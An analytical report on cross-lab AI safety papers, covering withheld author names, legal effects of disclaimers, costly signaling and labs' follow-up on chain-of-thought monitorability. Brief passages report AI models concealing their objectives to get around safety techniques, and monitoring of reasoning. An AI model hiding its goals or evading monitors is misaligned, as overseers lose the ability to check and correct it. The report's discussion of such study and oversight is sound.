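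The fourth name is a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. The affiliation may be a joke about the title of Gebru's six-page reply, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". Google had suspended Mitchell by the time the final version was due, and it fired her on 19 February 2021, accusing her of taking confidential documents out of the company. People who followed the story would have recognised her at once, so the pseudonym mainly let the authors follow Google's instruction while making fun of it.

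The acknowledgements open by stating that the paper has seven authors, but that "some were required by their employer to remove their names". The note doesn't identify the employer or the missing people, but Hutchinson, Díaz and Prabhakaran appear a few lines later among 26 people whom the authors thank for comments and discussion, as does Bengio. A reader with only the paper could work out that three authors were missing, but could not tell them apart from colleagues who had only read a draft.

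By then the names were no secret. VentureBeat had obtained a draft in December and printed all seven. MIT Technology Review also had a draft but left out the other Google authors because Bender, who pointed out that she herself had tenure, feared repercussions for them. She named all seven in her 2022 talk. Hutchinson, Díaz and Prabhakaran had evidently continued their careers at Google after losing their names on the earlier paper, since that April they had co-written the company's paper on PaLM, a very large language model, with Dean and many others.

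Google got most of the names removed but did not stop the paper. Goldberg (2021), who had read an earlier draft, wrote in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* that the final version was better in many ways. He also correctly expected the controversy to bring the paper a very wide readership. Bender's web page about the paper, *Stochastic Parrots*, lists more than thirty news stories and other pieces, along with translations or summaries in French and German. The University of Washington's UW News promoted the presentation on 10 March in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

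But the paper survived because two of its authors did not work for Google and one of them had tenure. If all seven had worked for Google, the order to retract would very probably have ended the project. The managers may have understood this when they offered removing names as an alternative.

The note in the acknowledgements also depended on which authors remained. None of the three people who signed under their own names still worked for Google, so they did not need the company's approval for a sentence about it. The authors who remain on a cross-lab paper usually include employees of other labs, who would have to show such a note to their own reviewers, and those reviewers might not like the precedent.

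Without an explanatory note, readers can't tell whether Google's researchers left the author list of the recommendation paper in protest, because the company told them to, or for some other reason. Simonite reports that in April 2021 several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called for industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. Papers like the recommendation paper would be easier to interpret if authors also had to disclose how many contributors were missing and whether an employer had asked for their names to be left out.

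### How often people withhold their names

Two lists from AI safety give an idea of how many people prefer not to appear by name.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports the results of a survey from spring 2023. The survey asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, and 51 responded. Of those, 33 allowed the researchers to list them as participants and 18 (35 percent) did not.

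This share is high given how little a name would have revealed. Schuett and colleagues collected names in a separate form from the answers, so the list shows only who took part. The answers were also uncontroversial. On average, 85 percent of respondents agreed with each of the 50 proposed practices, and 98 percent agreed that labs should review research internally before publication. Almost all of those who withheld their names must therefore have supported some form of internal review, even though their caution might seem to be a reaction against it.

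The 18 may have included academics and think tank staff, though, and some may not have bothered with the second form. The figure counts everyone who did not give permission, whether or not they were afraid to.

The other list comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 employee statement on the pace of AI development. A copy from 28 July, soon after the launch, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24 percent) were anonymous. Each anonymous entry still gives the person's employer, so readers can count the signatories from each company. The largest groups of signatories worked for Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62).

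Those 267 people are not clear evidence that the companies disapproved. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its other founders signed by name, yet the list includes anonymous Anthropic employees. It is hard to believe that they were hiding from an employer whose head had signed the same text. They may have wanted to avoid abuse online, questions from relatives, or trouble with a future employer. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed openly, but people with less secure jobs may still worry about a lower-level manager who disagrees with the chief scientist.

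An author can also be neither fully named nor fully anonymous. One OpenAI employee signed as "Roon", a pseudonym with a large social media following, so many readers know that person's opinions better than those of a colleague who gave a full name.

More people stayed anonymous on the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which criticised the companies directly. Six of its 13 signatories (46 percent) withheld their names. This fits the idea that people are more cautious when a text is more likely to annoy their employer, but 13 people are far too few to establish it.

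These percentages exclude people who were cautious enough to stay away altogether. Forty-one survey invitees never answered, and nobody knows how many lab employees read *Pacing the Frontier* and agreed with it but did not sign. The problem is worse for research papers because their organisers rarely offer anonymous authorship, so someone who would have signed a letter anonymously will usually be missing from a paper.

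### What a missing name tells a reader

When a lab researcher is unexpectedly missing from a paper's author list, a reader can estimate how suspicious to be. The numbers below are invented, but the method works with any others.

Suppose the reader starts with a 20 percent estimate that the employer objected to the researcher's taking part. If the employer did object, the researcher will be missing with probability 0.95, since a few people get permission after an argument or publish anyway. If it did not object, the researcher will still be missing with probability 0.6. The organisers may not have thought of inviting them, or they may have been busy, or unconvinced by the draft. The updated estimate is the share of all absences that come with an objection:

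(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 28 percent

As with weak wording, the estimate rises only a little because absence is common either way.

Late withdrawal is much stronger evidence. Suppose the reader learns that the researcher worked on the draft for months and came off the list shortly before publication. Employers that object don't always do so late, so give this a probability of 0.5 if there was an objection. People who have already done the work rarely leave at that stage without one, so use 0.05 otherwise:

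(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71 percent

An absence is about 1.6 times as likely with an objection as without one, while a late withdrawal is ten times as likely. The result still depends on the initial estimate and on how often people drop out for private reasons. A late withdrawal raises an initial estimate of 5 percent only to 34 percent. If people dropped out for private reasons in 15 percent of cases without an objection, instead of 5 percent, the 71 percent estimate would fall to 45 percent. Co-authors sometimes quarrel about the conclusions or change jobs halfway through, and a new employer may need to review the paper from the beginning.

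The absence of a whole company might be much stronger evidence of an objection than the absence of one researcher. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, for instance, lists 41 authors, none of them from Microsoft or xAI. If a company has five suitable researchers and each has a 60 percent chance of being missing for unrelated reasons, all five will be missing only 8 percent of the time without an objection. If an objection has a 95 percent chance of keeping all five off the list, their absence raises the probability of an objection from an initial 20 percent to about 75 percent.

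But the reasons are usually related. Organisers invite people they know, and if they know nobody at a company, all five will be missing. Suppose that accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6. The chance that all five are missing without an objection is then about 40 percent, and the estimate reaches only 37 percent. A missing company is therefore only slightly better evidence of an objection than a missing person, unless the reader knows that the organisers asked its staff.

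### Why late withdrawals stay hidden

Like an employer's edits, a withdrawal usually happens before the first public version, so only the other authors and some of the commenters will have seen drafts with the original author list. If someone is removed after submission, journals that follow ICMJE ask for an explanation and a signed agreement from the authors, including the person removed. Those statements go to the editor, not to readers, and a preprint has no editor to ask for them.

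The people who know what happened also have good reasons to keep quiet. The researcher may want to stay at the company or may be bound by confidentiality. The other authors may not want to expose a colleague, and they will probably need the same employer's permission for their next joint paper. Even a vague note can identify someone if only two or three people at the lab work on the subject.

"Stochastic Parrots" became public through an unusual combination of circumstances: Gebru posted about it on Twitter after losing her job, reporters obtained drafts with the full author list, her colleagues published their own account, and Bender could speak freely. If Gebru had accepted the order in November, the paper might have appeared with two University of Washington authors, and few readers would have had reason to ask whether anyone was missing.

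## Whether a joint paper binds the authors' employers

People who ask whether a paper binds a company may want to know whether it creates a contract, whether customers or investors could sue because it misled them, or whether an opponent could use it as evidence in another lawsuit. They may also mean that the company would lose trust if it abandoned a position its staff had taken in public, but courts don't decide questions of reputation like that.

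An employer disclaimer helps a company a great deal against a contract claim but hardly at all against the paper's use as evidence. Suppose staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the sentence "developers should preserve readable reasoning" with their employers' approval and the usual disclaimer. That sentence is firmer than anything in Korbak and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which only asked developers to "consider" monitorability. American law matters most for these companies.

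### Promises and the authority to make them

An American court will find a contract only if someone made a promise, someone else accepted it and, normally, something was given in exchange. The test sentence is an opinion about what a whole class of companies ought to do, not a promise. Its authors could hold that opinion while expecting their own employer to do the opposite.

A public announcement can create a contract with strangers, but it takes much more than a joint safety paper contains. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and added that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza, and won the £100 in the English courts. She could point to a definite sum and to something the company had asked her to do, and a reader of a safety paper can't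 point to either.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise even if the person who made it got nothing in return, provided someone reasonably relied on it. A start-up that sells software for reading chains of thought might fail because the labs switch to models that reason in internal numbers. To use this rule, it would need a promise it had relied on, and a statement about what labs "should" do isn't one. If a paper said "OpenAI will keep the reasoning of all its models readable until 2028", that would be a promise, and a court would then have to decide whether the authors could make it on OpenAI's behalf.

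Employees have actual authority when the company has told them, or given them good reason to think, that they may act for it. Publication approval lets researchers publish a text, but it doesn't let them commit the company to a way of training models.

Apparent authority depends on what the company has led outsiders to believe, so a researcher can't create it just by claiming to speak for the company. A job title can help create it, because the company confers the title. OpenAI's chief scientist could probably bind the company to an ordinary research contract with an outside tester. It is much less likely that he could commit it to giving up a whole family of model designs, since outsiders would expect the chief executive or the board to decide that.

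The disclaimer is most useful here. Someone who has read that a paper does not necessarily represent the authors' institutions can hardly claim to have reasonably believed that it did. This is true even if the authors wrote the disclaimer themselves, because the test is what a reader could reasonably think. The disclaimer would not help OpenAI if it had actually told its chief scientist to announce a policy in the paper.

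A technical organisation has been held liable through apparent authority before. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes safety codes for boilers, and in 1971 one of the volunteers who interpreted them was a vice president of a company that made boiler safety devices. He and the chairman of the responsible subcommittee arranged for the society to send a letter on its letterhead implying that a device from a competitor, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. The company's sales staff then used the letter against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law, although the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it, because it had put these people in a position where buyers would trust what they wrote in its name. A preprint with an affiliation line and a disclaimer gives readers far less reason for such trust, but a post on a company's website gives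 them about as much.

### Statements to customers and investors

A company can face legal action over a statement even if the statement isn't a promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has often done so when firms broke their own published privacy policies. Consumers can't sue under the FTC's statute, but many states have similar laws that let them.

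Such laws can apply to a company's replies to its critics. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its Asian factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued over claims he called false, and Nike replied that it had been taking part in a public debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because Nike was a seller making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The parties settled the following year for $1.5 million.

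"Developers should preserve readable reasoning" would be a weak basis for such a case because it makes no factual claim about anyone's product. "Our models' reasoning is readable, and we check it before every release" would be a much stronger one, especially on a page that sells the model to banks. A disclaimer in the research paper wouldn't help a company whose own marketing staff wrote that claim.

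SB 53, California's law on frontier models, also specifically prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and only the state attorney general can enforce the prohibition. An honest recommendation by a few employees would be an unlikely target.

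Investors have stronger remedies. Under the main American rule against securities fraud, they can sue over a false or misleading statement of fact if it was important, the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about it, and they lost money as a result. Companies can also mislead by stating opinions, for instance ones they don't hold. But courts are lenient about statements of ideals. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking its code of ethics, shareholders sued over the company's praise for the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because such codes express aspirations.

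It also matters who made the statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is the person or body with ultimate authority over its content and whether to issue it, and that helping to write it isn't enough. This favors employers of cross-lab authors, because no single lab has ultimate authority over a joint paper if the other authors can publish without that lab, as they usually can. The Court also treated attribution as strong evidence of who made a statement, so a note naming the individual authors carries some weight.

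A company can lose this protection by its own actions. In 2013 Tesla told investors that it might publish company news through Elon Musk's personal Twitter account. When Musk tweeted in 2018 that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, the Securities and Exchange Commission charged him with fraud and Tesla with failing to control what he posted. Each paid $20 million. A frontier lab that told shareholders to read its chief scientist's papers for news of its plans would run the same risk.

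### Anthropic as a listed company

These rules have mattered more to Anthropic since November 2026, when it went public in what the Associated Press called the biggest public stock offering ever (*Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Its private investors could already sue for fraud. Investors who bought shares in the offering can also sue over an important falsehood in the registration statement without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. Those who buy on the stock market can often sue over a misleading public statement they never read, because courts presume that it affected the price.

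*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its registration statement that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If an Anthropic researcher wrote in a joint paper that hidden reasoning had already made the company's monitoring unreliable, shareholders' lawyers would contrast that sentence with "may decline". In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because the company had described a data security risk as hypothetical after its staff had found an actual problem.

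The test sentence doesn't conflict with anything of this kind. But Anthropic's lawyers now have a reason to compare every draft by its safety staff with what the company has told investors, and they may ask for more changes than before. They also have a political reason, since Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the IPO filing warns investors the company's stance on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action".

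Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its safety researchers' recommendations little extra force. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Showing that the directors had ignored an employee's paper would not be nearly enough to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion over how to balance these interests.

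### An employee's paper as evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes exceptions for statements offered against an opposing party. These include statements the party adopted, statements by someone it authorised to speak on the subject and, under part (d)(2)(D), statements its employee made while working there about a matter within the scope of the job.

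An employee's statement can be used as evidence against the employer even if the employee had no permission to speak for it. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, from a treatise on evidence, gives the example of a truck driver who apologises after a crash and admits to having been drinking. Many courts used to exclude such an admission from a case against the trucking company because the company had not authorised the driver to speak for it. Under the current rule, the admission can be used.

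The ruling closest to a research dispute is *Callaway Golf Company v. Dunlop Slazenger*, decided by the US District Court for the District of Delaware in July 2004. Dunlop had three letters accusing people at Callaway of misconduct in developing golf balls. Liam Hayes, a Callaway employee, had sent one anonymously in 2001, alleging that Callaway was using Dunlop's confidential information. Nobody suggested that Callaway had authorised or adopted the letter. The judge admitted it as evidence anyway, because Hayes worked there at the time and was writing about research and development that appeared to fall within his job. The judge excluded the other two letters because no one could identify who wrote them.

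By the same reasoning, a court would probably admit the test sentence against OpenAI if an OpenAI safety researcher had written it. If a new OpenAI model with unreadable reasoning caused serious harm and the victims sued, they could quote the sentence to show that the company's own experts thought readable reasoning was important. OpenAI could still call witnesses to explain that the model had better safeguards than earlier ones, and the jury would decide whom to believe.

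A disclaimer that the views are personal changes very little here, because courts compare the subject of the statement with the person's work. In *Blue Lake Forest v. USA* (2010), the US Court of Federal Claims required that the statement "match the subject matter of the employee's job description". A paper on chains of thought would pass this test for researchers whose job is to study them, but not for an OpenAI accountant who co-wrote it. The affiliation line may not prove the match, since under *Rule 801* the statement "does not by itself establish" what the job covered.

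An author disclaimer could protect the company more, although its writers probably weren't thinking of lawsuits. With one, OpenAI could object that nobody has shown its employee made a particular claim. Judges care about authorship. In *Adams v. USA*, a case about a weedkiller sold by DuPont, the US District Court for the District of Idaho (2009) admitted a DuPont employee's internal email against the company. In a *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2009) in the same litigation, the judge excluded an unsigned memo because it was unclear who had written it. Korbak and colleagues' note has the opposite effect to an author disclaimer. It separates the authors from their employers by presenting the text as their individual views, which makes it easier to attribute each sentence to them.

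The rule also depends on whom an author worked for when the paper appeared. Tomek Korbak joined OpenAI only afterward, so his name does not make the paper an OpenAI employee's statement. Statements by outside co-authors generally don't count as the company's either. According to LexPlug's summary of the drug case *Sabel v. Mead Johnson Co*, the court refused to treat outside medical experts at a company-sponsored meeting as the company's agents. A litigant suing Google would therefore need to rely on the eleven Google DeepMind authors among the paper's 41.

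Courts have given published research with a disclaimer much less attention than letters and emails, so some of this is extrapolation. But scientists' internal work has hurt their employers. In 1983 Philip Morris made its researcher Victor DeNoble withdraw a paper showing that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. He told Congress about the work in 1994. The federal judge who found the big American tobacco companies liable for fraud in 2006 relied heavily on what their own scientists had written internally.

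Employer review can produce evidence. A manager who emails an author asking to remove a warning from a draft is also an employee writing about a matter within the job. Legal advice from the company's lawyers is usually privileged, but a request from the communications team usually isn't. The victims in the example might find the manager's email more useful than the paper, because it would suggest that the company knew about the danger and didn't want to publicise it. They could also use the paper only to prove that the company had received a warning, and that use isn't hearsay.

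### When a company promotes a paper

A company can associate itself with a paper after its employees publish it. OpenAI lists *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, as a publication on its website, under its name and logo. One commentator concluded from this that OpenAI somewhat endorsed the paper.

Under the law of agency, a company can ratify, or accept, an act that someone carried out for it without authority. Ratification generally applies only if that person acted, or claimed to act, on the company's behalf. Authors who state that they write as individuals have made no such claim, so the company has nothing to ratify. Even if OpenAI fully adopted the paper's recommendations, it would be adopting opinions about what governments and developers ought to do, without promising anything.

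Adoption matters more for evidence, because Rule 801 also covers statements that a company has shown it believes to be true. In *Wagstaff v. Protective Apparel* (1985), a federal appeals court ruled that a maker of body armour had adopted exaggerated claims in newspaper articles by reprinting the articles and giving them to people it did business with. OpenAI's page is a much weaker case because it reproduces the paper's employer disclaimer in full. A reader can take the page as evidence that OpenAI was happy to be associated with the paper, but that falls short of agreeing with it.

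If a lab's sales team sent *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to customers as proof that its models were safe, the case would look more like *Wagstaff*. The customers would have received the paper as part of a sales pitch, and a note from the authors on the first page wouldn't change that. Listing the paper among a company's research, as Scale AI does, is closer to what OpenAI did.

Companies still have some freedom to advertise research. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), one drug company sued another over a journal article comparing their treatments for premature babies. The defendant's side had paid for the research and then promoted the results. A federal appeals court held that the company could not be sued for false advertising over conclusions on an open scientific question, and that it could publicise them accurately. A lab that quotes a joint paper's findings correctly,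 with the stated limitations, therefore has a fairly strong defence against such a claim.

### The risk of an agreement between rivals

Competition lawyers have a different reason to worry about the test sentence. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If four labs agreed not to sell models with unreadable reasoning, customers might have to do without faster or cheaper products. Someone who wanted to sell such models might call the labs a cartel.

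A recommendation isn't an agreement, and a plaintiff needs more than proof that companies behaved alike. Each lab could have its own reasons for keeping reasoning readable, such as finding faults in its models more easily. But if staff of four labs spent months discussing a draft and published the sentence, and all four employers then dropped the same research within weeks, a plaintiff would present the paper as evidence of a private deal. The disclaimer would help the labs by showing that the authors didn't claim to commit anyone, but it wouldn't protect companies that had made such a deal.

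Good intentions are only a partial defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, and refused to consider the argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts are more tolerant of technical standards and usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition, but the process has to be fair. In the 1980s makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic pipe out of a fire safety code, and the Supreme Court let a competitor's claim against the largest of them stand.

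Companies and their employees have much more antitrust protection when they ask the government to act. *Frontier AI Regulation* mostly asks for laws, so its authors can rely on the rule that lobbying for legislation generally doesn't violate the Sherman Act, even if the law would hurt competitors. A paper that asks labs to restrict their own products has no such automatic protection.

European law is stricter about trade associations, and authorities can treat even a non-binding recommendation to members as an anti-competitive decision. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. Regulators would presumably view a pact to make AI safer more kindly, since its aim would be the opposite, but the case shows that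 an agreement about engineering can count as a cartel even when it has nothing to do with prices.

What the authors write and discuss therefore matters more than the disclaimer. They are safer if the paper leaves each company to decide for itself, sets no common date and proposes no punishment for companies that ignore it. They should also avoid telling each other about unreleased designs. Korbak and colleagues had scientific reasons for warning against firm commitments, but the warning also makes their paper look less like an agreement. Labs that want to go further can ask the US Justice Department to review an arrangement in advance.

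### What companies issue in their own names

Companies' own commitments don't carry these disclaimers, but they aren't always firm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one by its count.

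The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, published an *Issue Brief* on chain-of-thought monitorability in January 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic posted the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), in which eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed US government advice to adopt newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI issued a separate joint statement on cryptography three days later.

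| Instrument | Who speaks | What they promise | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep within their own limits | Nobody directly |
| Published safety frameworks | Each company separately | Tests, security measures and, in most cases, conditions for stopping | For large developers, California's attorney general |
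| Anthropic and OpenAI evaluation, 2025 | Each company, in its own report | Nothing about future conduct | Nobody, as there is no promise |
| Frontier Model Forum brief, January 2026 | The association | Nothing; it recommends "industry norms" | Nobody |
| Eight-company statement, 2 December 2026 | All eight companies | To support others in changing their encryption, with no date | Nobody, in practice |
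| Anthropic and OpenAI statement, 5 December 2026 | Both companies | To move their own systems to new encryption by the first half of 2027 | Regulators, and Anthropic's investors, if it was misleading |

The safety frameworks have gained the most legal force. They began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic (2025) still described its undertakings as "voluntary commitments" that August. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. So if Anthropic put "we will preserve readable reasoning" in its framework and then failed to do so, California could sue. Anthropic would face no such penalty if the sentence appeared only in an employee's paper.

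But companies write these frameworks and can rewrite them. METR found that all twelve provide for updates, and SB 53 lets a developer make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also puts its recommendations for the whole industry in one chapter, separate from the company's own undertakings in the chapters on its safety roadmap and risk reports. So even in a company's official policy, a statement about what developers should do isn't necessarily a commitment by the company to do it.

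In the 2025 evaluation, Anthropic and OpenAI checked each other's models for problems such as misalignment, invented facts and safeguards that were easy to bypass, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from joint safety evaluation* (2025). Any agreement about access would have been private, so an outsider couldn't enforce it. But each company is answerable for what it published about the other's products in a way it would not be for a few employees' opinions.

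The Forum's brief is the closest of these texts to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which it cites twice, but it goes further on model design. The paper suggests that developers might consider whether to proceed with a design whose reasoning can't be monitored. The Forum recommends that, "all else equal", they prefer designs that have to write their reasoning down, at least until researchers have equally good ways of looking inside models. It also advises against training the reasoning to "look nice". But it adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, so each member is free to ignore them. That also makes it harder to argue that the members agreed to restrict competition.

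The two December statements show that a company's name on a text doesn't make it a specific promise. The eight companies "strongly support" the government's guidance and are working to help others follow it, but it is hard to imagine what would count as a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a date by which their own systems would be ready and said critical ones would be ready sooner. They also said publicly that they had restricted access to their findings and were strengthening the safeguards on their models. These are claims about present facts, so a regulator could act if they were false.

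The migration date is harder to enforce. Neither company appears to have promised it to anyone in exchange for anything, so a contract claim would probably fail. American securities law also gives listed companies considerable protection for statements about their plans. If Anthropic hasn't finished the migration by July 2027, investors suing over the delay would have to show that the company knew in December 2026 that it would miss the date.

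## What a joint paper signals about individuals and companies

A promise that no court would enforce can still be believable if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Economists and political scientists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning it. A costly signal is a statement or act that would hurt someone who didn't mean it, which gives other people a reason to believe it.

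Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A driver who indicates left, for example, has nothing to gain from misleading the driver behind. Cheap talk is less informative when the speaker benefits from being believed whether or not the statement is true, as an AI company does when it tells the public that it takes safety seriously.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs are each deciding whether to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. Either lab would gain 10 from looking responsible and lose 20 if it later broke the promise. Lab A intends to keep the promise and sees a 10 percent chance of having to break it, while Lab B sees an 80 percent chance of breaking it. The promise is worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 to Lab A and 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6 to Lab B, so only Lab A makes it, and outsiders can tell the two apart. Now suppose that researchers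 at both labs publish the same idea as a personal recommendation. Each lab still gains 10 from the publicity, but would lose only 1 if it later ignored the recommendation. With the same probabilities, approving the paper is worth 9.9 to Lab A and 9.2 to Lab B, so both labs approve it and their approval doesn't help readers tell them apart.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), the report by Helen Toner and two colleagues that annoyed Sam Altman, applies this theory to AI. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published it, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down. The report uses four types: tying hands and sunk costs, which scholars of international relations already knew about, and instalment costs and reducible costs, which Quek added in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. CSET's examples concern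 governments and companies, but the types also fit individual researchers.

| Type | Where the cost comes from | A researcher's version | A company's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a public commitment | A head of research recommends readable reasoning and would look foolish training models without it | Promising to publish monitorability scores with each new model |
| Sunk costs | Payment at the start, whatever happens later | Resigning in order to speak | Building a large set of tests |
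| Instalment costs | Payments that continue into the future | Staying on safety work while colleagues move to better rewarded products | Running models that are easier to monitor but more expensive |
| Reducible costs | Payment at the start that the sender can partly earn back | Spending years on methods that are useful only if reasoning stays readable | Investing in models that people can understand, and selling them to cautious customers |

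CSET's definition fits tying hands best, because someone who has sunk a cost bears it whether or not they back down. Sunk costs are convincing instead because few people would bear them for a cause they didn't care about. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. That may not carry over from states to AI companies, but it suggests that a modest investment in readable models could persuade people if it would pay off only for a company that kept its models readable.

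A joint paper signals commitment mostly by making it harder for the authors and their employers to go against what it says later, but this effect is weak. An employer disclaimer reduces the consequences a company would face for ignoring the paper, and an author disclaimer does the same for the authors.

### What authors and employers risk

A researcher who publishes a warning against an employer's wishes risks losing the job and any unvested shares. Employer approval removes most of that risk, so publishing becomes much weaker evidence of how strongly the author feels. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with what *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) called a dire warning about AI. Even readers who think the warning is exaggerated can accept that the researcher probably believes it, having given up a job at Anthropic.

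Researchers who publish with their employer's approval still stake their scientific reputations on the paper. If chains of thought turn out to be useless for catching misbehaviour, Korbak and colleagues will have been publicly wrong about their own subject. This is a reason to trust their technical claims more than their advice that companies "consider" something, because no later event could prove that advice wrong.

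A senior researcher's signature is weaker evidence of sincerity than a junior researcher's, because the senior researcher risks less by signing, but it is better evidence of what the company may do. Jakub Pachocki was unlikely to lose his job over a paper on chains of thought. But he directs OpenAI's research, and if the company starts training models whose reasoning nobody can read, reporters will ask him why he recommended otherwise. A junior researcher could reply that someone else made the decision.

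A long author list adds less information than one might expect, because people who work together tend to think alike. If the opinions of any two authors have a correlation of 0.2, then the opinions of *n* authors provide about as much information as those of *n* / (1 + 0.2(*n* − 1)) independent ones. That number is 4.6 for 41 authors and just under 5 for a thousand, and it always stays below 5. People also sign more readily once they have seen who signed before them.

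The number of signatories matters much more when they threaten to act. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. He returned within days. Researchers who write safety papers don't threaten to leave if companies ignore them.

Names from rival companies make a warning more credible when the rivals would normally disagree. If only Anthropic's staff warned against a certain model design, readers might suspect them of trying to discredit a competitor's product. They would have less reason to if the competitor's researchers signed too. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, says that the industry has "many bitter rivalries",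 so a consensus among its staff deserves attention.

Rival labs share some interests. The big labs might all gain from rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, and they all gain when the public trusts AI. If a joint paper benefits every company whose staff signed it, the companies' rivalry is no reason to believe its claims.

An employer takes some risk by approving a paper, since lawyers and reporters may later compare it with what the company did. Refusing is also risky, because researchers who can't publish may leave, and a refusal that becomes public can attract far more attention than the paper would have, as Google found with "Stochastic Parrots". A company might approve a paper because it agrees with it, wants to keep its researchers happy, or expects good publicity, or because no one senior read the draft. Only the first of these reasons amounts to support, but in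 every case the company was willing to let its employees' names appear, so permission is stronger evidence of tolerance than of support.

Even a company that only tolerates a paper gives readers some evidence about its plans. A lab that firmly planned to switch to unreadable reasoning within a few months would probably have hesitated to let its chief scientist sign *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In July 2025, readers could infer that OpenAI had no such plan, or that whoever approved the paper hadn't heard of it.

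### What the labs did after the chain-of-thought paper

The author list is a weaker guide to the labs' intentions than how far they followed the paper's advice, for example by publishing monitorability scores.

OpenAI's record is the easiest to follow. In December 2025 it introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, and reported that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable". A company can sometimes make reasoning easier to monitor by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, but this uses more computing power, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". OpenAI wrote that paying this tax might become necessary. It could describe the tax without spending anything, but paying it would add to the company's expenses every time someone used the model.

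In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) released most of the test data and some of the code so that other developers could report on their own models. They also promised to publish results in the system cards of OpenAI's future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitorability remained "an important layer in our AGI safety strategy". They had already added results to the cards of four existing models, including o3, which came out three months before the joint paper.

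Twelve researchers, including Pachocki and Bowen Baker, signed this post, but it is on a company website and describes what "we" at OpenAI will do. That makes it much closer to a company-level commitment than the joint paper was. The condition lets OpenAI back out if it decides that monitorability no longer matters to its strategy. It would then have to announce the change or wait for someone to notice the missing scores.

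Outsiders can only partly check the scores. Guan and colleagues held back some tests that use private or restricted data. OpenAI also shows users only summaries of its closed models' reasoning, so outsiders can't properly rerun the tests on those models. The April release also changed how some scores are calculated. On one test, monitorability had seemed to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues concluded that noise caused the drop, and their new method marks such results as too unreliable to report. Their statistical argument is convincing, and they published the code, but a company that grades its own models makes many choices like this.

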